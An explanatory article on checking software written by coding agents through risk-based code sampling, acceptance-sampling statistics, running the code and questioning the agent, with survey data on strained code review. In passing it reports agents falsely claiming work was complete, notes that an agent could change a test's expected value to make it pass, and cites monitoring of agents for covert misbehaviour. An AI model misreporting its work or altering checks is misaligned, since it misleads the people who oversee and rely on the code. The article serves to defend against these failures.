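# Checking agent-written software without reading every line: code sampling, profiling and questioning the agent

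## Why agent-written code is checked without being read in full

A coding agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, run in a loop with tools for reading, writing and executing code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits its work or something stops it. A developer who asks for a page where customers can download old invoices gets back files that work, or appear to, without having written any of the code.

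Agents produce code faster than the people responsible for it can read it, but those people must still decide whether to use the software. They can read some of the source code closely, run the program and measure what it does, and ask the agent why it built the system as it did. It helps to know some common software development terms before considering what each method can prove.

Programmers look at a change as a diff, a list of the lines it adds, removes or alters. If an agent shortens the payment term on an invoice from 30 days to 14, the diff may be one altered line, whereas a new payment system may take thousands of lines across dozens of files. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for checking before it joins the main code. This checking is called code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues,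 2026) describes how it usually works. One or more colleagues read the change and comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Besides finding defects, review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, so a team that reads less loses some of its understanding of the system even if no extra defects get through.

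A test is code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, an invoice of 100 euros taxed at 20 per cent must total 120 euros. Tests are part of verifying, which means gathering evidence that the software does what its owner wants, while reviewing means reading the code. The two overlap, since a reader may discover that a program does the wrong thing, but neither can replace the other. A reader can notice a password written into the source even when every test passes, but can also approve a sensible-looking routine that stalls when a customer has 10,000 invoices.

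### How far output has outrun reading

In an invented example, agents wrote all 60,000 lines of code in an invoicing service. The code contains 3,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and 300 of them handle money, permissions or deletion.

Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour and so needs 200 hours to read the whole service. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company, the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At that pace, one reader would need 20 to 33 weeks, and by then agents will have rewritten much of the code read first. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer in an interview study whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. This is one person's recollection, not an average, but reading that much new code would take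 33 to 67 hours a week. Even at twice the assumed speed, it would take more time than the median reviewer has.

Better evidence of how this pressure affects review comes from a single company with several hundred engineers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. To estimate what AI tools contributed, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using the tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their more conservative estimate was an increase of 1.46 times at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026.

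The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read grew even more. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

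Even these figures overstate how much reading remained. He and colleagues separated reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. Silent approvals held steady at about half of all pull requests, while reviews with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. A silent approval may follow an attentive reading of code that needed no comment, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code or only clicked to approve it.

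The before-and-after comparison of developers supports a causal claim about output, but the review figures only describe one company over time, and other changes there in those months may have contributed to them. The measured quality of the software did not collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since such counts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A team that reads less of its code may also notice fewer of those defects.

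Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied far more firms in far less detail, using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analysis of engineering teams' work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the data covered 300 million work events, such as pull requests, from more than 700 firms between 2021 and March 2026, and the study used differences in when firms introduced coding agents to compare them before and after. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The average review time rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Completed features showed no statistically significant increase.

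That measurement covers the time from a pull request's submission to its merging into the main code. It includes days in a queue as well as hours of reading, so a longer wait does not by itself show closer review. But the share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments on each rose by 35%, which suggests that reviewers did work harder. This is rather different from the thinning that He and colleagues saw, and automated review may explain some of the difference. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that agents took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests in the Harvard data, compared with 84% at the company in He and colleagues' study. Typical firms therefore seem to have handled the extra load by giving reviewers more work and letting pull requests wait longer, rather than by automating review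 as that unusually AI-minded company did.

The finding on delay is open to question. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the Harvard work, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that its own data showed pull requests moving faster. But Jellyfish was describing AI coding tools in general, including assistants that only complete lines a person is typing, so the two statements may both be true. Chen and Stratton also caution that firms have adopted agents only recently and many are still working out how to use them.

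*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an analysis of open-source repositories from 224 organisations active in AI. Pull requests with traceable AI authorship were less likely than others to receive a formal human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect the habits of the people who submit the most AI-written code more than any special treatment of the code itself.

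One way to handle the volume of code is to have AI review it, and a few companies forbid human review altogether. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, however, developers who used automated review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This does not show that the tools are useless, since the most overloaded developers may be the first to adopt them. Respondents did report that their own reviewing had changed. About 71% said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem.

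### What developers say about reading agents' code

Pull request records show how much people reviewed but not how well, so researchers have to ask them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who currently use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. In the same survey, 55% found it hard to review large changes or changes spread over many files.

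Agent-written code is hard to check for reasons besides its volume. In the same survey, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. More time would give them limited help, because they struggle to recognise a fault even when they are looking at it. And 41% often met agents that claimed to have completed a task when parts were missing or broken. Missing parts are especially hard to find in a diff, because it shows the lines that changed, not the lines that should have been added. To find them, the reader must already know what the change should contain and compare the diff against that.

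How reliable the percentages are depends on who answered. Wu and colleagues recruited over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America. They received 583 submissions and kept 203, of which 124 came through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific. The largest group they discarded was 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes, when the questionnaire was designed to take 20 to 30. Such strict screening is probably unavoidable now that bots can fill in surveys, though it may have excluded some honest respondents who worked quickly. Nearly two-thirds of those who remained lived in the United States, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample or claim to have one.

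The answers are also self-reports, and respondents who agreed that review cannot keep up were giving an opinion about capacity, not a measurement of it. Yet 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated, so perhaps many developers believe the practice is failing and continue it anyway. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which suggests that respondents meant fairly different levels of care by "carefully reviewed".

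### The precedent of the compiler

Programmers have stopped reading a machine's output once before, with compilers, which translate source code into the instructions a processor executes. FORTRAN, which its developers described in 1957, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with automatic translation, and checking every generated instruction became less and less practical. Ferris and Bonilla trace the methods engineers developed instead. In 1967 John McCarthy and James Painter proved the correctness of a compiler for arithmetic expressions. By 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards had published programs for testing FORTRAN compilers. In 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed checking each translation separately by comparing the compiler's output with its source. Xavier Leroy described a realistic compiler with a formal proof of correctness in 2009, and two years later Xuejun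 Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and looked for cases where the results differed.

Programmers presumably stopped reading compiled code before they had proof that compilers were correct. The first proof on the list came ten years after FORTRAN and covered only arithmetic, so for a good while they presumably trusted their compilers only because the compiled programs kept giving right answers. The precedent shows only that people can have good reason to rely on code nobody has read, provided that the reason comes from something other than reading.

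Whether the same can hold for coding agents is less clear, and Ferris and Bonilla themselves call the analogy limited. A compiler starts from source code in a language with defined rules, and those rules determine whether its translation is right. An agent starts from a request in English. If the owner of the invoicing service asks for a late fee on overdue invoices, the request leaves open whether the fee is a fixed sum or a percentage, whether it applies once or every month, and whether it covers invoices that the customer is disputing. The agent must infer these details, and its code can implement them flawlessly and still not do what the owner wanted. A proof that the code matches the request would not catch the error, because the request did not specify those details.

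A coding agent can also often modify the tests for its own work, whereas a compiler cannot edit the programs used to test it. Suppose the tax test described earlier fails because the program returns 100 and the test expects 120. The agent can make the test pass either by fixing the program or by changing the expected value to 100. Agents also act on files, databases and running services whose state affects what they do, and many agents are proprietary products that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

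Pnueli's idea of checking each output separately seems to apply to agents better than the other methods used for compilers, because it doesn't require trusting the agent in general. With an agent, however, someone first has to write down what the code was supposed to do.

### What a reading, a run and an explanation are evidence of

A spot check is a close reading of part of the source code in order to judge the whole. It can be very precise about the part that is read. Someone who reads the refund function in the invoicing service can see whether it checks the user's permission before it pays out, even in circumstances so rare that no one would think to test them. The reading gives only indirect evidence about the other 2,999 functions, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the reader chose the sample. Reading the code also can't fully show what will happen when the program runs,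 because that depends on settings, stored data and other people's software that the function calls.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs it was given. If a clerk without permission requests a refund and the running service refuses, that result reflects the behavior of the whole system, including the code nobody has read, and it holds even if the source is hard to understand. But the service may respond differently to another kind of account or to a refund requested by a different route. A profiler, which records where a running program spends time, memory or other resources, has the same limits because it measures only the work the program was doing at the time. A check may also observe something other than what the owner needs to know. In the healthcare system that Ferris and Bonilla studied, several monitors reported success after confirming that steps in the backup process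 had occurred, but they did not establish that a usable backup existed.

Some of what an agent does can't be seen in the code it produces. It may have read a file of passwords or deleted data along the way, and detecting that requires a record of its actions. Few developers seem to monitor these actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or accessing the internet, without looking closely.

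An explanation shows only what the agent says about the code, which may be false. Asked about the architecture of the invoicing service (its parts, their dependencies, and the rules that hold across them), an agent may answer that every refund passes through a single permission check. That sentence covers all 3,000 functions at once, which no spot check or test run can do, and it takes five seconds to read, so it appeals to an owner who is short of time. But developers have seen agents falsely claim that work was complete, which is reason enough not to take such statements on trust.

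If a reader finds a refund function with no permission check anywhere on the path to payment, or an unauthorised clerk obtains a refund in a test, the service has a defect. A false explanation from the agent doesn't prove that the service has a defect, because there might be two sound permission checks where the agent described one. To find out, the owner has to search the source for every place that can issue a refund, or try each route with an account that should be refused.

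## Choosing which code to read

Reading all of the invoicing service's code would take 200 hours. If its owner can spare 24, they should choose what to read by first considering what harm the software could do.

The owner therefore starts by listing the failures that would matter. For an invoicing service, these might include charging a customer twice, showing one company's invoices to another, refunding money that nobody is owed, and deleting records that the law requires the company to keep. The owner then looks for the code that could cause each failure. A text search can find every call to the payment provider, every command that deletes from the database, and every place that decides what a user may see. The owner marks the functions that contain them, along with any functions whose results they rely on. In the invented service, these are the 300 functions that handle money, permissions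 or deletion. At the service's average of 20 lines per function, they total about 6,000 lines, and the owner reads all of them in 20 hours. The owner spends the last four hours reading 60 functions drawn at random from the other 2,700.

Financial auditors divide their work in much the same way. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, an auditor examines every item for which relying on a sample would be an unjustified risk, and samples only from the rest. The full reading of the refund code and the sample of sixty from the other 2,700 functions likewise give separate results, and neither is evidence about the other group.

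The random sample also tests the marking. If one of the 60 supposedly ordinary functions issues refunds, the search missed at least one way the software moves money and may have missed others, so the owner should redo the marking before going on.

### Drawing the sample

To sample code at random, the owner must decide what counts as a unit, such as a function or a file, and list all the units. Functions are small, so the owner can read many of them from all over the service in four hours. But a function can look correct by itself and still be wrong where it is used, for example if it returns an amount in cents to code that expects euros. A file keeps related functions together, which makes such a mismatch easier to notice, but the owner might read only six files in the same four hours.

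A commit is a recorded batch of changes to the code. It can show what the agent was trying to do and which tests it altered, so it suits a team that checks new work every week. It is a poor unit for judging the current service, because later commits may have replaced the code, and a function that agents have edited 20 times appears 20 times in the list of commits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a larger unit, the "contribution", which has a single purpose and may contain hundreds of commits. That suits its aim of testing whether the responsible people understand their work, but it would give someone looking for defects very few items to sample.

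Functions seem the best unit to sample for the invoicing service, provided the reader also looks at the surrounding code. The owner should decide beforehand what makes a function defective, such as any fault that would need fixing before release. Otherwise a reader who is keen to finish may excuse a fault after seeing it.

Like a diff, a list of functions doesn't show what the agent left out. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, which they can't find by sampling the recorded ones. The PCAOB therefore suggests starting from later cash payments and checking whether the books contain the purchases behind them. Similarly, the owner of the service can sample the list of requirements and trace each sampled one to the code that fulfils it. This would reveal, for example, that no code sends the required reminder for an overdue invoice.

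The agent should not choose the sample. If asked for 60 representative functions, it will pick them for some reason, perhaps because they are the tidiest or the ones it worked on most recently. Nobody then knows what chance each function had of selection, so the probabilities in the rest of this section don't apply. The choice may also be related to where the defects are. For example, an agent that misunderstood how credit notes work has no reason to pick its credit-note code for a second look. GitLab, which sells software development tools, similarly warns that a reviewing agent that shares the author agent's assumptions tends to miss the same cases. An agent could also steer a reader away from unfinished work, but the sample is unsound even if it doesn't.

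A safer routine starts by freezing one version of the code, so that the agent can't tidy the chosen functions before anyone reads them. A parser, a program that splits source code into its grammatical parts, then lists every function, and a random number generator picks 60 from the list. The agent may write the listing script, but a function missing from the list can't be selected, so the owner should compare the total with a count from another tool. People shouldn't pick by hand either, because someone scanning a list of names can't tell how likely they were to choose each function. The PCAOB nevertheless accepts this kind of "haphazard" selection as a way to get a representative sample.

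The reader won't understand some of the chosen functions, perhaps because their effect depends on settings stored elsewhere. Replacing them with easier ones would remove the most obscure code from the sample. *AIRA* (2026), an inspection framework for AI-generated code, has reviewers mark a check they cannot resolve as unknown and, if the check is critical, treat it as a conditional failure until someone has run the code. Auditors usually count an item they cannot test as a deviation from the rules. The owner can likewise count the function as defective until someone determines whether it is.

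### What a clean sample proves

The mathematics of acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing, where Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s. The US military later used the method on ammunition. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none could leave soldiers with bullets that fail. Inspectors therefore tested a random sample from each batch and used the result to decide whether to accept the batch. American auditors have had a standard for sampling a company's records since 1983.

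Let p be the share of functions that are defective. A function drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such functions are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one defective function is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of functions are defective, a reader needs 59 randomly chosen functions for at least a 95% chance that the sample will include a defective one. If 1% are defective, the reader needs 299. Greater confidence also requires more audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that, at a 5% failure rate, 45 audits give a 90% chance of encountering a failure and 90 audits give a 99% chance.

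The formula treats the draws as if a function could come up twice. In practice the owner removes each function from the list after drawing it, which makes the remaining defective ones slightly easier to hit. With N functions of which D are defective, the exact chance of meeting at least one is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n functions from N. For a small program of 200 functions with 10 defective, 51 draws are enough for 95%. For the 2,700 ordinary functions with 135 defective, the answer is 58, almost the same as the 59 from the simpler formula. *Epidemic Informatics and Control* (2026), which applies acceptance sampling to infections in a region, considers the simpler version adequate when the sample is less than a tenth of the whole. So a service ten times as large would need hardly any more reading to support the same claim about its percentage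 of defective functions. The same percentage would of course mean ten times as many defective functions.

An owner who has found no defect in n draws can still estimate how bad the code could be. By the rule of three, the highest defect rate that would still have had a 5% chance of producing this result is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

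For 60 clean functions, the rule gives an upper limit of 5% and the exact formula gives 4.9%, or about 130 of the 2,700 ordinary functions. Similarly, under the audit standard, when the highest tolerable rate is 5%, finding no deviations in 60 items may be enough to accept that the true rate is lower. A stricter limit requires a larger sample. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 2% after 150 clean items and 1% after 300.

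The figure of 130 is an upper limit, and the best guess may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious limits in later decisions can lead to bad ones. An owner who multiplies 130 defects by the cost of repairing each one may scrap a good service. The paper recommends combining the sample with what people already know. If an earlier service from the same agent had defects in 2% of its functions, that rate should inform the estimate, though it is less relevant if the model or the kind of task has changed.

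These figures assume that the reader notices every defect in the code they read. Auditors treat this problem separately from the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, since someone who examines every document may still fail to recognise an error. Let d be the detection rate, the share of defects present that the reader notices, and suppose that each defective function has one defect. Each draw then reveals a defect with probability pd, so the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. If the reader notices half of the defects, the required sample grows from 59 functions to 119.

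A reader may notice fewer than half of the defects in the code they read. In *Sample-Driven Inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin examined 30 data sets from studies of software inspection and found that a single reviewer had a mean chance of 0.27 of finding a given fault. Those reviewers were checking software documents under study conditions, so the figure may not apply to a developer reading an agent's code. A lower detection rate requires a much larger sample. The table gives the number of functions a reader must sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect.

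| Share of functions that are defective | Reader misses nothing | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 110 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 221 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,109 |

The invoicing service needs somewhat smaller samples than the bottom row shows, because those samples are more than a tenth of its ordinary functions. Finding no defects is also weaker evidence when the reader misses many of them. If the reader notices half of the defects and finds none in 60 functions, the upper limit on the defect rate is still 9.7%, or about 260 functions. If the reader notices only 27%, the limit is 18%, or nearly 490 functions.

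Finding one defect in the 60 also raises the limit, from 4.9% to about 7.7% even for a perfect reader. Repairing that function does not restore the original limit, because the sample was evidence about the functions nobody read. The owner also should not keep repairing defects and drawing fresh samples until one comes up clean. If 5% of functions are defective and the agent fixes only the ones that readers find, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no defects. The chance that at least one of ten such samples contains none is about 38%.

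### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample gives every ordinary function the same chance of selection. This supports a claim about all 2,700 functions together, but some parts of the service may by chance go almost unread. If 100 of the functions produce tax reports, there is a 10% chance that the sample of 60 includes none of them.

Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the functions into groups and drawing from each. Suppose the ordinary code has four parts of 675 functions, and the owner draws 15 from each. When the draws are proportional to group size, as they are here, the chance of finding a defect is at least as good as with a simple random sample, though the improvement may be small. If all 135 defective functions are in one part, the chance rises from about 95% to 96%. It is more useful that the owner sees some of every part.

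Fifteen clean functions from one part are weak evidence about it, because up to 18% of its functions could still be defective. Adding the limits for the four parts would overstate the total, giving nearly 490 defective functions when the 60 clean draws taken together put the limit at about 130. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that each limit already allows for an unlucky sample, so adding them assumes that all four samples were unlucky.

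Risk-weighted sampling takes more of the sample from code that seems likely to be defective. Suppose 27 of the 2,700 functions are defective, and the owner has a warning sign that picks out 540 functions, including 18 of the defective ones. A random sample of 60 functions from the whole service has a 45% chance of including a defective one. Taking 40 from the suspicious functions and 20 from the rest raises this to 76%. The benefit depends on how well the warning sign predicts defects. If it had picked out 540 functions with no defects, the same split would have lowered the chance to 22%.

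A sample weighted toward suspicious code exaggerates a service's defect rate unless the result is corrected. Suppose a service has 2,700 functions, 540 of them suspicious, and its owner reads 40 suspicious functions and 20 others. If 4 of the suspicious functions are defective and none of the others are, the sample's defect rate is 6.7%, which would mean 180 defective functions in the whole service. But the 10% rate among suspicious functions applies only to those 540, so the corrected estimate is 54 defective functions, or 2% of the service. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this kind of correction whenever the mix of cases in a sample differs from the mix in use. The correction works only if every function had a known, nonzero chance of selection. An owner who reads only the suspicious code can report its defects but can't estimate how many the rest contains.

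### What makes code worth reading first

A function may be worth reading first because a defect there would do a lot of harm or because a defect is likely. Permission checks are worth reading first mainly because of the potential harm. One mistake could expose every customer's invoices, so the owner would have reason to read these checks even if agents made fewer mistakes there than anywhere else. The same reasoning supports the advice in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026). Danjou, a founder of a company that sells tools for merging code, saves his deepest reviews for changes that alter behavior, touch shared interfaces or are hard to undo. He only spot-checks changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, provided the tests pass.

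Other signals point to code where defects seem likely to survive testing and review. One is concurrency, which means that parts of a program run at the same time. For instance, two refund requests might arrive together and both read the customer's balance before either one reduces it. A test can pass many times without revealing such a fault, because it may appear only when the timing is unlucky. Automated review may not help much either. GitLab describes a company that runs several specialised AI reviewers on its code and still considers subtle concurrency bugs one of their weaker spots. Defects can also survive in error paths, the code that runs when something goes wrong. If the payment provider almost never fails to respond, the code that handles a missing response almost never runs.

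Frequent changes and length are harder to interpret. Agents may have rewritten a function eight times because they never understood it, or because the owner keeps asking for improvements. A function of 100 lines is more likely to contain a defect than one of 20, but it takes five times as long to read. Reading long functions is a better use of time only if they contain more defects per line than short ones.

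Developers do act on such signals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said that with pull requests containing a lot of AI-generated code they paid more attention to whether changes were unnecessarily large or complex, and half required additional human review for high-risk changes. The survey shows where developers expect trouble but did not measure whether they find more of it there. Jarmak warns that "Diff size is not risk" and treats large diffs and the other usual signals as guesses for each team to check. The case for reading permissions code first therefore seems fairly secure, because it depends on the consequences of a mistake, but the case for favoring large or frequently changed functions is weaker.

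There is some evidence that concentrating attention helps in general. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on monitoring agents for covert misbehavior. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, sending people only selected cases improved the detection rate by about 15% compared with spreading their attention over everything. The experiment didn't involve ordinary code review, so it is better evidence that selection helps than of how much it would help there.

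An owner can also use a small sample to decide where to read next. Thelin and colleagues give an example with five design documents containing 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 severe faults. A reviewer first inspects a fifth of each document and finds 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 faults, then reads the rest of the two documents with the highest counts. Those two contain 10 and 20 faults, so the reviewer wrongly passed over the document with 15. Even so, the reviewer has read passages containing 64% of the faults for 52% of the effort of reading everything. Runeson and Thelin later found, in *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness* (2003), that the method beat a random choice of documents in most cases, even though the faults were spread rather evenly.

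The owner of the invoicing service can do this with the 15 functions sampled from each of the four parts, and put any extra hours into the part with the most defects. But counts this small can mislead. If 10% of the functions in a part are defective, there is still a one-in-five chance that a sample of 15 will include no defective ones.

An AI reviewer can read all 2,700 functions and flag the ones that look wrong, but using its verdicts as measurements takes more work. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes how to combine AI judgments with human ones, but the calculation needs the AI's error rates, which people generally have to estimate from items they have checked themselves. Jarmak recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases to estimate what the monitor misses. If the AI flags 100 functions and the owner finds nothing wrong in a random 60 of the other 2,600, as many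 as about 127 of the 2,600 could still be defective, which is nearly the same limit as before the AI review.

### When an agent repeats its mistakes

Software inspectors noticed long ago that mistakes recur. Thelin and colleagues cite Tom Gilb and Dorothy Graham's argument that the same types of fault appear in different forms throughout a document. Coding agents probably repeat mistakes too, although direct measurements seem scarce. The same model may write every part of a service, so if it rounds tax incorrectly in one place, it may do so wherever the service calculates tax. Agents also read existing code before adding to it and may copy a faulty pattern from one file to the next. If a request doesn't specify whether prices include tax, the agent may guess once and write 40 functions that depend on that guess.

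The formula still holds when defective functions are clustered, as long as the owner draws individual functions at random. The chance of drawing a defective function depends on how many there are, not on how close together they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states independence as one of the assumptions behind its audit numbers, but for a known share of defective functions, random drawing alone provides that independence.

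When defects are concentrated in a few files, drawing whole files is less likely to find one than drawing the same number of functions individually. Suppose the 2,700 functions are in 270 files of ten, and the owner reads six files, or 60 functions. If every function in 5% of the files is defective and the other files are clean, the owner has made only six draws, and the chance of meeting a defect is 26%, compared with 95% for 60 functions drawn individually. The owner would need to read more than 50 files, or over 500 functions, to reach 95%. If the same number of defects fills half of each file in 10% of the files, the chance with six files is 47%. Reading the latest 60 functions an agent produced has a similar weakness, since they may all come from one task and depend on the same guess.

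The detection formula also overstates the chance of finding a defect when the same mistake is repeated. It treats each defect as a fresh chance to notice a problem, but a reader who doesn't know the tax rule will miss every function that breaks it. Suppose every defect in the service is the same mistake, and the reader has a 50% chance of being able to recognise it. The formula gives a 95% chance of finding a defect in 119 functions, but the true chance is just under 50%, and reading the whole service would not raise it above 50%. Adding a second reader with different knowledge would help far more than reading another hundred functions.

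Clustering is an advantage, though, once someone recognises a repeated mistake. If 40 of the 2,700 functions contain the same tax error, a random sample of 60 has about a 60% chance of including at least one of them. An owner who recognises the error can search for the pattern and find many of the others without reading the whole service. Auditors likewise look at the nature and cause of deviations as well as counting them. If the cause is a misunderstanding about tax, the owner has to go back to every function that uses tax, whatever the sample implied about the average, whereas a mistyped label probably affects only one screen.

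### When one defect is enough

Acceptance sampling suits bullets because the army cares about the share that fail, and a batch with a few duds may still be usable. Software can be unacceptable because of a single defective function. If one ordinary function lets any customer download any invoice, the service has a serious security hole even if the other 2,699 functions are perfect, and whoever discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

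Random reading is very unlikely to find that function. A sample of 60 from the 2,700 functions has a 2.2% chance of including it, and a reader who notices half of all defects has a 1.1% chance of finding the hole. The sample would need 2,565 functions to have a 95% chance of including it. If three functions had the hole, the sample would still need 1,705 to have the same chance of including at least one of them. Jarmak makes a similar point about deciding when an agent may act without approval, arguing that rare but grave failures may require more observations than anyone can collect, in which case a spotless record is not enough to justify more freedom.

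The share of defective functions can also make software look worse than it is. Some defective functions never run, and others fail only on inputs that no customer sends. Similarly, an auditor may find that a payment lacked the required approval but was still proper. How often users encounter a defect depends partly on how often the defective code runs, which a profile of the running service can help show.

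The owner can read all the code marked dangerous, given enough time. But the marking may have missed some dangerous code, so the owner needs a check that covers all 3,000 functions, such as an automated search for every database query that doesn't restrict its results to one customer. The owner could also change the service so that ordinary functions can't access payments or other customers' records, which would leave fewer places where a single unread mistake could do serious harm.

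## Reading the sampled code

The owner of the invoicing service now has 360 functions to read in 24 hours, made up of the 300 that can do serious harm and the 60 drawn at random. How many defects the owner finds depends on the detection rate, the share of the defects present that a reader notices. A reader can probably raise this rate by reading every function in the same deliberate way, and can measure it by planting defects or by comparing results with a second reader.

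### Following one input through the code

Before opening a function, the reader writes down what it should do. Real Python, a site that teaches programming, recommends basing this description on the original request or specification. For a function that applies a credit to an invoice, the reader might write that it should reduce the amount due by the credit, never take that amount below zero, and record the credit exactly once. Without this description, the reader can judge only whether the code looks reasonable, as agent-written code usually does.

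Automated tools can first catch mechanical faults, such as calls to functions that don't exist. They also flag some passwords left in the source, but they detect these by the variable's name, so they can miss a password stored under an ordinary name.

The reader then follows one input from where it enters the program to where the program stores the result. Suppose a clerk enters a credit of 50 euros against an invoice of 120 euros. The web form sends the text "50.00", a function converts it to 5,000 cents, the credit function subtracts this from 12,000, and the database should end up with 7,000. Writing down the value at each step exposes places where the program confuses euros with cents or drops a value.

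At each step, the reader also asks what happens if that step fails. If the connection drops after the database has stored the credit but before it has stored the new amount due, the customer has a credit on record and still owes 120 euros. Errors can also come from the functions that call this one. If one of them gets no response within ten seconds, it may retry and apply the same credit twice.

A reader who suspects that the service can apply the same credit twice should confirm it before anyone changes the code. The reader can test this by applying one credit twice in a copy of the service. If the second attempt lowers the amount due from 70 euros to 20, the fault is real. If the amount stays at 70, a safeguard elsewhere stopped the second credit, and an agent told to fix the supposed fault might have damaged working code.

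### Faults to look for in agents' code

Agent-written code tends to contain certain faults that a reader can look for, although much of the evidence for them comes from developers' own experience. One is the stub, a placeholder for code nobody has written yet. For example, a currency conversion function might always return an exchange rate of 1, which passes every test that uses only euros.

Stand-in values can be subtle. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes adding a feature to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Users can supply an access token, a key that identifies them, but don't have to. The agent wrote functions that required a token, and when this caused an error, it passed them an empty piece of text whenever there was no token. The program worked, but every call to those functions now needed the same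 workaround. The right fix was to mark the token as optional by adding one character to a function's definition.

A swallowed error is a failure that the program catches and then ignores. In this invented example, the service marks an invoice as refunded even if the payment provider has rejected the refund:

```
try:
    send_refund(invoice)
except Exception:
    pass
mark_refunded(invoice)
```

Agents also duplicate logic that already exists. Doernenburg's agent built web addresses from scratch in several places and often left out an option that the existing functions supported. If the invoicing service calculates tax in two places, someone may correct the rate in only one, so that invoices and credit notes use different rates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a study by the analytics company GitClear in which duplication rose while refactoring,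 the tidying of existing code, fell by more than half as a share of all changes. Those figures cover software development as a whole, so they don't show how much of the change came from agents.

Code can also pass a particular test but give wrong results for other inputs. The tax test described earlier expects 120 euros for an invoice of 100, so a function that adds 20 to every amount will pass it. The reader can catch this by trying an amount that isn't in any test.

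A needless dependency, such as a whole package of date functions used only to add 30 days to a date, gives the owner more of other people's code to trust and keep up to date. Real Python warns that agents sometimes import packages that don't exist, and that attackers can publish malware under the invented names.

Long comments that justify a workaround are also worth checking. Suppose the agent wrote an eight-line comment explaining that the refund code waits two seconds so that the database can "settle". The wait may be hiding a fault in which the code reads the balance before another part of the service has finished changing it. The reader can remove the wait in a copy of the service and see what breaks.

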